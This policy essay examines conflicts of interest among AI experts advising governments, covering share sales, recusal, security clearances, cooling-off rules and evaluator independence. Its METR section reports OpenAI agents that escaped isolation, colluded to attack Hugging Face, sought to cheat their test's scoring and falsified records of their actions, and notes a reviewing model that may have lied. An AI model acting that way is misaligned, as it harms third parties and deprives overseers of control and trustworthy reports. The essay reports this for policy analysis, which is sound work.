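Special government employees cannot use section 1043. A part-time adviser therefore lacks the tax benefit that a full-time recruit would get when selling the same shares, and has good reason to ask for a waiver instead.

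A tax certificate also doesn't help a recruit who has no buyer for her shares, and until its listing Anthropic largely controlled when staff could sell. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a tender offer, which lets staff sell some of their shares at a set price. *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* (Gülen, 2026) reported that former employees could also take part. A recruit who missed the offer would have had to keep her shares, and stay out of decisions that affected them, until another chance to sell.

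Nobody can be sure what an unlisted share is worth either. According to SmartAsset, private buyers usually start from the company's last funding round and any private trades they can find. Protos calculates in *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* that Anthropic's board valued a share at about $71.43 at the end of September 2026. Nine days later, a private market indicated $85.10. The difference would have been worth almost $1.4 million to our researcher, so an ethics officer who had to approve a "fair" price would have struggled to choose one.

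Anthropic's listing made its shares much easier to value, but staff still can't sell them all at once. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% once the first quarterly results are out. To sell the rest, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days before the sale goes through.

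### What divestment can cost

If the researcher had sold all her shares in the April tender offer, she would have received about $2.6 million. The table shows what those shares would have been worth later, using prices from Protos and Mint and the first-day closing price from *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

| 2026 | Price per share | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
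| April tender offer | $25.91 | $2.6 million |
| May funding round | $58.90 | $5.9 million |
| November public offering | $83 | $8.3 million |
| Close of first day's trading | Just over $97 | $9.7 million |

By the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, she would have missed a gain of about $7.1 million before tax. She would have to work 35 years in a government job paying $200,000 a year to earn that much. Diversified funds would probably not have made up much of the difference, since US share indexes were at seven-month lows that day.

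The tax certificate is worth far less. If she had paid $2.89 for each share and owed 25% tax on her gain, then without a certificate she would have paid about $575,000 in tax and had $2 million left to invest. With one, she could have invested the full $2.6 million and paid the tax later. Even if she never had to pay the tax, she would have saved only about a twelfth of what she missed.

These losses are clear only in hindsight. If a scandal had ruined the company in May, the government's rules would have left her much better off than her colleagues. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sold shares in the April offer, according to Protos, so even one of the best-informed people thought it sensible to sell some of his holdings.

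But the April price was the one investors had paid in February, and in May they paid more than twice as much. Someone who has to sell unlisted shares may get a price that is several months old, while the price of a listed share reflects the latest news.

The cost of divestment may also affect who applies. A researcher who expects her company to become ten times as valuable expects to lose more by selling her shares than one who thinks the company is overpriced. A strict rule could therefore leave the government short of people who expect AI to advance very quickly, although some of them would accept the loss because they think the work is urgent.

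### Ian Hogarth's fixed price

Britain's technology department, DSIT, used an unusual method to remove this kind of stake when it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its new AI taskforce (later AISI) in June 2023. Hogarth owned shares in four companies whose business fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2025) explains that Hogarth sold his shares in the first three, and also in Faculty, although DSIT did not think Faculty had to be included. He sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value at the time of sale. He kept his Stability AI shares but arranged to make no personal gain from them.

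Under the American rules, an official whose sale takes six months still profits if the price rises in the meantime, and has to stay out of matters that would affect the price. Hogarth's sale price was fixed, so from his first day he had nothing to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value, and he could take part in the taskforce's main work while the paperwork went through.

It may have been very expensive for him. Three weeks before his appointment, investors paid $11.23 for an Anthropic share, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*, or about $1.12 adjusted for the later split. Shares worth $100,000 at that price would have been worth $7.4 million at the public offering. DSIT does not say how much he owned, and he might have sold long before 2026 anyway.

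Any rise in the shares' value between his appointment and the sale went to the buyer. A department that copies this method should check who is buying, because selling valuable shares cheaply to a friend or business partner would be a gift. Recruits must also be able to afford this method. An investor with stakes in dozens of companies can give up one more easily than an employee whose savings are nearly all in her employer's shares.

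DSIT used recusal for the remaining conflicts. Hogarth stayed a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to keep out of its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope. He also agreed to keep out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on what he learned as chair. These limits were workable because they mostly affected his outside job and a few purchasing decisions, so he could still do nearly all of his government job.

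### Collin Burns's few days at CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI, then replaced him by the end of the week. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and few candidates could have known more about the models that CAISI tests.

The accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report, says he started work on Monday and the White House forced him out on Thursday. The Post's unnamed sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic and that some senior White House people had not known about his selection. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in "onboarding", the formalities for new staff, when the department picked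 Chris Fall instead. She had corrected her article, which first said Burns would leave CAISI. MeriTalk and NDTV later treated him as a former director. Both versions could be true if he started work before his appointment was complete.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. No public account gives the number of shares, the date or the price. If Burns sold at the price of the April tender offer, he received less than half of what investors were paying about a month after he lost the job. His taxes may also have depended on whether he had formally started, since only an employee can get a certificate under section 1043.

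Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Ball thought this dispute was obviously why Burns lost the post. The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. If Ball is right, the White House rejected Burns over his past employment, which he could not change, even though he had dealt with his financial interest.

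The White House could also have had a reasonable concern. Under the one-year limit, a director who had just left Anthropic would normally have to stay out of tests of Anthropic's models, which were among the most important CAISI had to examine. CAISI could have let a deputy handle those tests or asked for an exception. But officials could have considered all this before he sold anything.

The avoidable mistake was letting the sale come before the appointment was certain. A recruit usually can't undo a sale of shares, while the government can change its mind within days. Officials could finish the background checks and get every necessary approval before asking her to sell. Until she sold, she would have to stay out of matters affecting her shares, and the agency might lose a few weeks of her help. Experts at other companies have presumably noticed what happened to Burns, and some may now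 ask for this kind of protection before they give up anything.

### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Matt Clifford's conflict, by contrast, arose when he took a company job while holding a public post. Clifford, a venture capitalist, was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI.

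DSIT had dealt with Clifford's earlier conflicts in detail. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (DSIT, 2025) lists the conditions for his post as the prime minister's adviser, most of which restricted what he did as an investor. He could make no new investments in AI or related fields, and he had to try to sell his stake in Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed. He also had to stay out of his venture capital firm's investment decisions until ten weeks after the appointment ended.

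On 31 July 2026, officials learned that the chair of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) intended to join Anthropic. He planned to remain chair. The science minister wrote that officials agreed safeguards with him in August (McDonald, 2026). He would stay out of ARIA decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and would not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company.

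On 4 September, two days after the news became public, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the new job as a global lobbying role and pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds is related to AI or uses it. She asked whether a conflict could ever be too large to manage through recusal.

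On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign. He announced it the next day, saying he did not want his Anthropic job to distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). McDonald let him stay until 6 November under stricter conditions, to give the agency time to adjust. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards and had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process, but he did not say when a conflict would be too big for recusal to manage.

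There is no evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic, but the arrangement would have been hard to run even with a perfectly honest chair. Suppose ARIA has £100 million to divide between AI and biology. If the chair stays out of the discussion on AI but argues for spending £70 million on biology, he is also arguing for AI to get £30 million. He could avoid this only by staying out of the whole budget, which would leave much of his job undone.

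How well recusal works also depends on the other people in the organisation. When a chair leaves the room, those who remain often know what he thinks, and some may rely on him for their next appointment. This is much less of a problem when a junior adviser leaves.

Before agreeing to a recusal, an organisation could list the decisions the person would have made in the past year and count those that affected the company. If only three out of 40 did, someone else can take them, but if 25 did, the person is wrong for the job unless they give up the company role. Officials should give more weight to decisions that only that person can take. Hogarth would have failed this test if he had kept his Anthropic shares, because his taskforce's main purpose was to evaluate companies like Anthropic. Selling them made his remaining conflicts manageable. Clifford could not solve his problem by selling shares,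 since he was going to work for the company.

### Getting a security clearance

An expert who has dealt with her shares may still lack the security clearance to see some of the evidence. Much model testing involves no secrets, but a tester needs classified information to judge whether a model gives accurate help with a nuclear weapon. Intelligence about which hostile groups are using AI is often classified too.

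In the United States, a clearance usually involves these steps:

1. An agency sponsors the expert, because she cannot apply by herself.
2. She fills in a long form about her homes, jobs, travel, finances, drug use and foreign contacts, much of it covering the past ten years.
3. Investigators check records and interview her and people who know her.
4. Officials weigh the results against 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as debts, foreign influence and dishonesty.
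5. If they approve her, she signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. She can then see only the classified information that her work requires.

In early 2025 a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average, long enough for some of a recruit's knowledge to go out of date. Agencies can sometimes grant temporary access, and an expert can start on unclassified work while she waits. But if she sells her shares before the decision and is then denied clearance, she may end up without the job as well.

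Foreign nationals face a much higher barrier. American rules generally reserve clearances for citizens. An agency can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States could share with her country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of her life. This excludes a lot of AI talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Those who have become American citizens can apply for clearance, but having close relatives in China may slow the process or count against them.

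Britain puts more weight on how long applicants have lived in the country. They normally need about five years of residence for the clearance that gives regular access to secret material, and ten for the highest level. Some posts are open only to British citizens. AISI requires only basic checks for many jobs, so it can hire researchers from abroad for work that doesn't involve secret material.

Vetting is designed to find people who might leak secrets or be blackmailed, not to test whether their advice is independent. An engineer with $8 million in a developer's shares and no debts might pass more easily than an independent academic with family in Shanghai. Companies with defence contracts can also get their employees cleared for that work, whereas most academics have no reason to hold a clearance. A government that needs a cleared AI expert quickly may therefore find that most candidates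 work for the companies.

### Who may advise, and what they may say later

Controlling clearances gives a government some power over its critics. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have mostly refused to second-guess such decisions since. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at the company where Krebs then worked. An adviser who needs a clearance for most of her work might therefore hesitate to disagree publicly with a president.

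An expert's secrecy agreement with the government lasts long after the job ends. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence usually have to submit relevant writing to the government before they publish it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had not submitted, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. An AI expert who left government could face restrictions from both her old company and the government. She might need a lawyer to tell her whether she could repeat even something already public.

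There are good reasons for much of this secrecy. A report that explains exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. But secrecy also lets officials choose what the public hears. Suppose a cleared adviser warns that a model is unsafe, and ministers publish only the reassuring parts of her report. She can't correct them without risking prosecution, and outside experts can't tell that anything is missing.

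An agency can limit the damage by keeping less of its work secret. It could classify the details of a dangerous test but publish how many tests its staff ran, how long they had and whether the model passed. The adviser could then at least say publicly whether she agreed with the result.

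## Cooling-off rules for officials who leave for AI companies

Cooling-off rules bar former officials from certain jobs, contacts or subjects for a set time after they leave government. Secrecy laws still protect classified material after an official leaves, but much of what an AI company would want from her is not classified. Cooling-off rules also affect the advice officials give while still in government, because an official may already be thinking about her next employer.

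The rules are meant to prevent three harms. An official might do a company a favour in the hope of a job. After joining the company, she might use confidential government information to help it, or use her friendships with former colleagues to get a hearing that others wouldn't. The Civil Service Commission's *BARs policy review*, which covers the British rules, includes the risk that an employer gains an unfair advantage from someone who knows its competitors' sensitive information. An AISI tester who examined an unreleased Google model and then joined Anthropic would create this risk. If Google thought such moves were common, it might show AISI less.

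The harms also last for different lengths of time. Test results on an unreleased model may lose most of their value within months, while an official's friendships in government can last for years. Any favour to a future employer happens before the official leaves, so a waiting period prevents it only by making the job less attractive.

### American, British and European rules

| | United States | United Kingdom | EU institutions |
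|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | Permanent ban on lobbying about specific cases they worked on | Rules apply for one year, or two for senior civil servants | Must report new jobs for two years |
| Top officials | No lobbying of their old agency for one year | No lobbying of government for two years | Normally no lobbying of old colleagues for one year on matters they handled |
| Political leaders | Two years for the most senior | Two years for ministers | Two years for commissioners, three for the Commission's president |
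| Can government stop someone taking the job? | Not under these rules | It can advise against it | Yes, if the job conflicts with the institution's interests |
| Main penalty | Prison or a fine | Bad publicity; ministers are expected to repay severance | Disciplinary action or loss of pension |

The American rules, in section 207 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, mostly restrict whom a former official may contact, not where she may work. A tester earning $150,000 at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could join Anthropic the day after she left. If she had tested one of Anthropic's models, the law would probably bar her permanently from trying to influence federal officials about that test on the company's behalf. But if she had helped write a standard for all developers, she could lobby CAISI about it at once, because the permanent ban covers only matters involving specific parties.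 Her director, earning $210,000, would have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency about anything.

Either of them could help Anthropic behind the scenes. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a former SEC lawyer who may not write to the agency about a proposed rule but may advise the colleague who does. The rules are even looser for part-time advisers, because the one-year ban does not apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year.

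Breaking these rules carries the same prison terms as breaking section 208, the conflict-of-interest law for serving officials. According to FindLaw, the government can also sue for $50,000 per violation or the amount the person was paid.

Britain's Business Appointment Rules are broader but much weaker. They can restrict the work itself as well as lobbying, and they cover secondees. Officials below the top two ranks need to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, such as when the new job would draw on commercially sensitive information. Their own department usually decides. For most AISI staff that would be DSIT, which also depends on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. Civil Service World's *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules* reports that the Commission has begun auditing how departments handle these cases.

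Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases. The government then closed it and gave its work on former ministers to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission (Thomas-Symonds, 2025). According to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*, ACOBA's advice had no basis in law, and a former chair called the committee "toothless". Ministers who seriously break the rules are now expected to repay their severance of three months' salary, but no law requires it. In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission called for stronger rules, according to *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026).

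For ordinary staff, Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations lets an institution forbid a new job or set conditions on it if the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. This could matter a great deal for the AI Office, whose staff see information that developers must hand over by law. But in 2022 the European Ombudsman urged the Commission to forbid jobs more readily.

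### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

Sunak left office as prime minister in July 2024. About 14 months later, he asked ACOBA about becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to charity, advise the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends, and have no contact with the British government.

ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) considers each of the three harms. The committee did not think people could reasonably see the job as a reward. Sunak had launched Britain's AI Safety Institute and hosted a summit on AI safety, which might have benefited Anthropic, but he had made no decisions specific to the company. His only recorded meeting with it was a round table of several AI companies in May 2023.

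The committee was less sure about what he knew. Fourteen months, a change of government and rapid change in AI had made his information less current, and the Cabinet Office knew of nothing that would give Anthropic an unfair advantage. Still, the committee found it hard to show that everything he had learned was obsolete, as it would be for any former prime minister. It therefore told him never to use privileged information and restricted the subjects he could advise on.

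The committee worried most about his contacts. Anthropic had a large interest in British policy, and the committee thought any approach he made to the government for the company would look like lobbying. For two years after leaving office, he was not to lobby for Anthropic, start any contact with government on its behalf, or advise it on government contracts.

The two years ran from Sunak's last day in office, so those bans covered only about the first ten months of the job and ended in July 2026. The ban on using privileged information remains, as does Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying by its members. There is no sign that Sunak broke any condition, but outsiders could hardly have found out if he had, because his work was internal to the company. ACOBA relied on accounts from Sunak and the Cabinet Office, and on Anthropic's written promise to keep him away from lobbying.

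### Moves that the rules hardly touch

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, co-led the state's working group on frontier AI. The group's June 2025 report helped shape SB 53, the safety law that now binds Anthropic. In January 2026 he became a trustee of the Anthropic trust that can elect most of the company's board. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Anthropic says he will lead its policy work and relations with governments. Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reports that he had started running a research centre at Stanford only the month before.

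Nothing suggests that he shaped the report to please Anthropic. But he knows how the group weighed the arguments and which officials listened, which could help a company influence the next law. Cooling-off rules for state officials probably would not have applied to him, because he advised California as an outside expert. A government could close this gap by including a short cooling-off period in the terms of appointment for such groups. That might deter some academics, although a year without lobbying would make little difference to most of them.

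His second move raises a similar problem inside the company. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, but a trustee who might later take a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. The trust could set its own waiting period before trustees can take such jobs.

George Osborne, Britain's chancellor from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI to lead its international expansion (Bicer, 2026, *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles*). His two-year cooling-off period had expired long before. OpenAI was founded only seven months before he left the Treasury, so he is unlikely to have done it favours in office or to have learned government secrets about today's AI. He is probably valuable to OpenAI because he knows finance ministers, officials and investors in many countries. No cooling-off rule of normal length would stop him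 from using those contacts, and the British rules protect only the British government. His case is very different from Matt Clifford's plan to work for Anthropic while still chairing a public agency.

### What happens when governments restrict later jobs

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a pay threshold in section 207 to study how much federal staff care about leaving for industry. The one-year lobbying ban applies to most staff only if their basic pay reaches the threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In the records of 22 million employees, they found 33 agencies where salaries bunched just below it. About half of the staff in those agencies seemed to be holding down their pay to avoid the ban, at an average cost of $6,400.

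The SEC provides a useful check because its staff were exempt until 2013, and their salaries bunched below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now faced the ban, also increased their enforcement. This suggests that the prospect of industry jobs had made them more lenient, although the earlier study of SEC lawyers found that those who joined specialist defence firms had been tougher than their colleagues.

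The staff whose pay clustered just below the cooling-off rule's threshold had earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues, but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the limit. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same clustering among congressional staff after a 2007 law set a similar threshold. A rule with a pay threshold can therefore keep able people out of senior posts. An agency could avoid this by applying the ban to particular jobs, whatever they pay.

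Kalmenovitz and colleagues also built a model, which predicts that extending the one-year ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of federal recruits by 0.13%. It predicts that abolishing the ban would raise leniency by 1.7%. These figures are rough, and Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of another draft, puts the increase from abolishing the ban at almost 3%. The effects are small in either case, partly because staff can stay below the threshold.

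Evidence on electricity regulators is more discouraging. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared US states before and after they passed such laws. Industrial electricity prices fell by 5% to 9% relative to trend for about four years, then caught up. Household and commercial prices did not change significantly. The utilities may have found other ways to influence regulators, or regulators may have had to let prices follow costs.

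Law and Long also traced 97 commissioners after they left office. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. Their separate paper, *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with these laws had less expertise. The sample is small and states differ in many ways, so the laws may not have caused all of these differences. But we would expect such differences if the laws deterred people with good prospects in industry.

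*Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that cooling-off laws for state legislators cut the share who became registered lobbyists within a year of leaving by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%. About 15% fewer new candidates stood for office, with the largest drops among independents and moderates. Sitting legislators became more likely to seek re-election, unlike the utility commissioners, who left sooner.

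The kind of ban may explain the difference. A fixed waiting period is the same length whenever an official leaves, so it gives her a reason to put off leaving. But if she is permanently barred from cases she worked on, each new case widens the ban, which gives her a reason to leave early. A government tester who expected to be barred from working for any company whose model she had examined might well leave after examining one or two companies' models.

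### A longer ban, paid leave or a narrower ban

The main argument for a longer ban is that a former official's access can stay valuable for more than a year. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a former regulator who had left within the past two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the recruit's knowledge, which could be an unfair advantage or ordinary competence. Two years after leaving, an official who had written AI policy might also still know most of the people who apply it.

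The number of recruits a government would lose depends on what the ban forbids. Two more years without lobbying would hardly matter to an engineer who plans to go back to training models. But a ban on working for any frontier developer could cost her $1.5 million for each year she waited, at OpenAI's average rate of stock-based pay, and her skills would go out of date. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, which finds a small effect on recruitment, can't be used to estimate the effect of this broader ban because it describes a lobbying ban across the whole federal workforce.

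It therefore makes sense to treat testers and policy officials differently. A senior official who helped decide whether to regulate developers could face a two-year ban on lobbying for them. A tester could face a much shorter wait before joining a developer, to protect what she knows about unreleased models.

Governments could pay her during that wait. Britain expects permanent secretaries, the top official in each department, to wait three months before taking an outside job. Former European commissioners can receive 40% to 65% of their salary for up to two years, depending on how long they served, though they may take other work. For testers, a six-month wait on full pay would probably be long enough for most confidential test results to go out of date. If five people on $200,000 left CAISI each year, the leave would cost $500,000, or 5% of the centre's annual budget. That is a lot for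 a small agency, but losing access to a developer's models because the developer feared leaks to rivals would be much worse.

Paid leave works only if the tester stops seeing new secrets when the leave begins. Ideally, she would stop as soon as she started talking to a company about a job. She would already have to stay out of matters affecting that company, but she might still be able to test a rival's model. Officials could move her to other work once the talks began. She might delay telling them about the talks to avoid being moved, so the agency would need to promise that telling them early would not harm her.

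A ban limited to certain subjects would let her start her new job sooner. It could bar her for six months, for example, from working on products that compete with an unreleased model she had tested, and from helping her new employer prepare for tests she had helped design. But one person at AISI may have tested every leading developer's models for the same danger, so even a narrow ban could cover her whole speciality. It would also be difficult to enforce from outside the company. Governments could ask the new employer to sign the conditions, as Anthropic did for Sunak, and suspend its public contracts if it broke them. This would give a company that wanted those contracts a reason to keep her away from the forbidden work.

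Contact bans need an exception for technical help. Section 207 has one for people who get in touch solely to provide scientific or technological information, as long as they follow procedures the agency accepts. CAISI could set up such a procedure in advance and require a written record of each conversation. Otherwise, a former senior tester who now works for a developer might hesitate to warn her old colleagues that models had learned to recognise one of their tests.

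## Academics, independent evaluators and scientific panels

Governments can also consult people who work for neither a ministry nor an AI company, such as professors, nonprofit testers and members of expert panels. They are less likely than company staff to own shares they would have to sell. But even those who have never worked for a developer may depend on one for money, computers or access to its models.

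### What academics can learn from released models

Researchers can learn a lot from models that are already on sale. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, a mix of academics and nonprofit researchers, used a paid OpenAI service to retrain its GPT-4o model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or threatening answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. An official who knows this result can ask any developer whether it has checked for similar side effects in its own training.

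The team could do this only because OpenAI sold the service. A company can suspend accounts that break its terms of use, and someone who tries to get dangerous answers from a model in order to report the weakness can look just like someone who wants the answers. In 2024, several hundred researchers signed an open letter asking developers to promise not to ban or sue people for good-faith safety testing.

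Researchers who download a model's trained parameters can examine its internals and repeat their tests years later, and nobody can withdraw their access. But downloadable models are often less capable than the best commercial ones, and they come without the monitoring that companies put around their own products. These researchers could tell a minister how such systems tend to fail, but not how a developer's unreleased model performed in recent tests.

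Academics also need computing power. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University found in 2024 that with careful programming, four specialised chips could train a model with one billion parameters in 18 days. A model of that size is enough to study how training works, but it is tiny by current standards. The US government runs a pilot scheme that gives researchers shared computing power, but its contributors include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

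### Company money in universities

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies at some point. If an official picked five academics at random from such a group, the chance that none had taken company money would be at most about 3%.

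The study does not show that the money changed anyone's findings, but evidence from medicine gives some reason to worry. A 2017 Cochrane review of drug and medical device studies found that those with company sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions. This may be because companies sponsored the more promising products, and the result may not apply to much AI research, which doesn't evaluate a product. Company money might have more effect on which questions academics study than on what they find.

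Some professors also work for companies part-time. Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for a decade. He left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how that would affect the company. Before then, an official who listed him only as a Toronto professor would have missed his tie to Google.

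Excluding every academic who has ever taken company money would be a waste. A student prize ten years ago is a much weaker tie than a grant that pays half a laboratory's staff and is due for renewal next spring. An official could ask what share of a laboratory's money and computing comes from developers, and what would happen to its work if that support ended.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

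Companies give independent evaluators access that most academics don't have. One of them, METR, takes no payment from developers for its assessments and relies mostly on donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects money from wealthy donors.

Refusing payment avoids the kind of trouble Epoch AI had with FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to most of the problems, but its contract with Epoch AI barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until OpenAI announced a new model's score in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open.

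OpenAI allowed an outside investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at the company over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms OpenAI set.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They established that:

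- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents apparently wanted to understand how the test they were taking would be scored, so that they could cheat.
- Many agents looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, but all those the investigators found were small trials.

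No outsider could have learned this from released models or from Hugging Face's side of the attack. The investigators also checked whether OpenAI had given them complete records. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 from a broader search. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen agent messages to their senders, and concluded from this that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

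The investigators had very little time to read the transcripts. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each one. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a person would need roughly 50 hours to read one million. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that the investigators could not rule out that it had lied.

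OpenAI also limited the questions, agreeing to seven, one of which it had added. They covered which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its plans to prevent another attack, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, a news site, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such causes and check whether the planned remedies address them, which could take weeks or months. A minister could learn from the published report what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

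OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version had more than 100. In return, METR could state whether the cuts mattered. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places it had marked. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know where something important is missing.

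In a footnote, METR says that it needs good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but it still had something to lose by displeasing the company, even though it held no shares and took no fee.

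METR also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. That is 4% of the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre, so few outside teams could have paid for the same work. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board uses public money to investigate US aircraft crashes. It can issue subpoenas, and the manufacturer has no say over its final report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

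On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic. They would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They could also check whether staff followed safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Sam Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI "will do the same" (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*).

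The companies were more cautious in private. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly, but without revealing the redacted material.

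Other evaluators need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Anthropic plans an intermediate level at which evaluators would get more information and could publish without approval. Evaluators may be called "independent" whether or not they need approval, so an official who reads a favourable review should check whether the evaluator was free to publish a damning one.

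Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial requirements, but Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will help test Anthropic's models, is harder to judge. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a commercial partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the Accenture managers who sell work under the partnership would presumably not welcome a harsh report on Anthropic from their colleagues.

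Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomes the access but thinks the team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, or about 880 for each METR evaluator. Most of those employees do not train or test models, so the ratio overstates the problem, but the FAA had one official for every 33 of Boeing's representatives.

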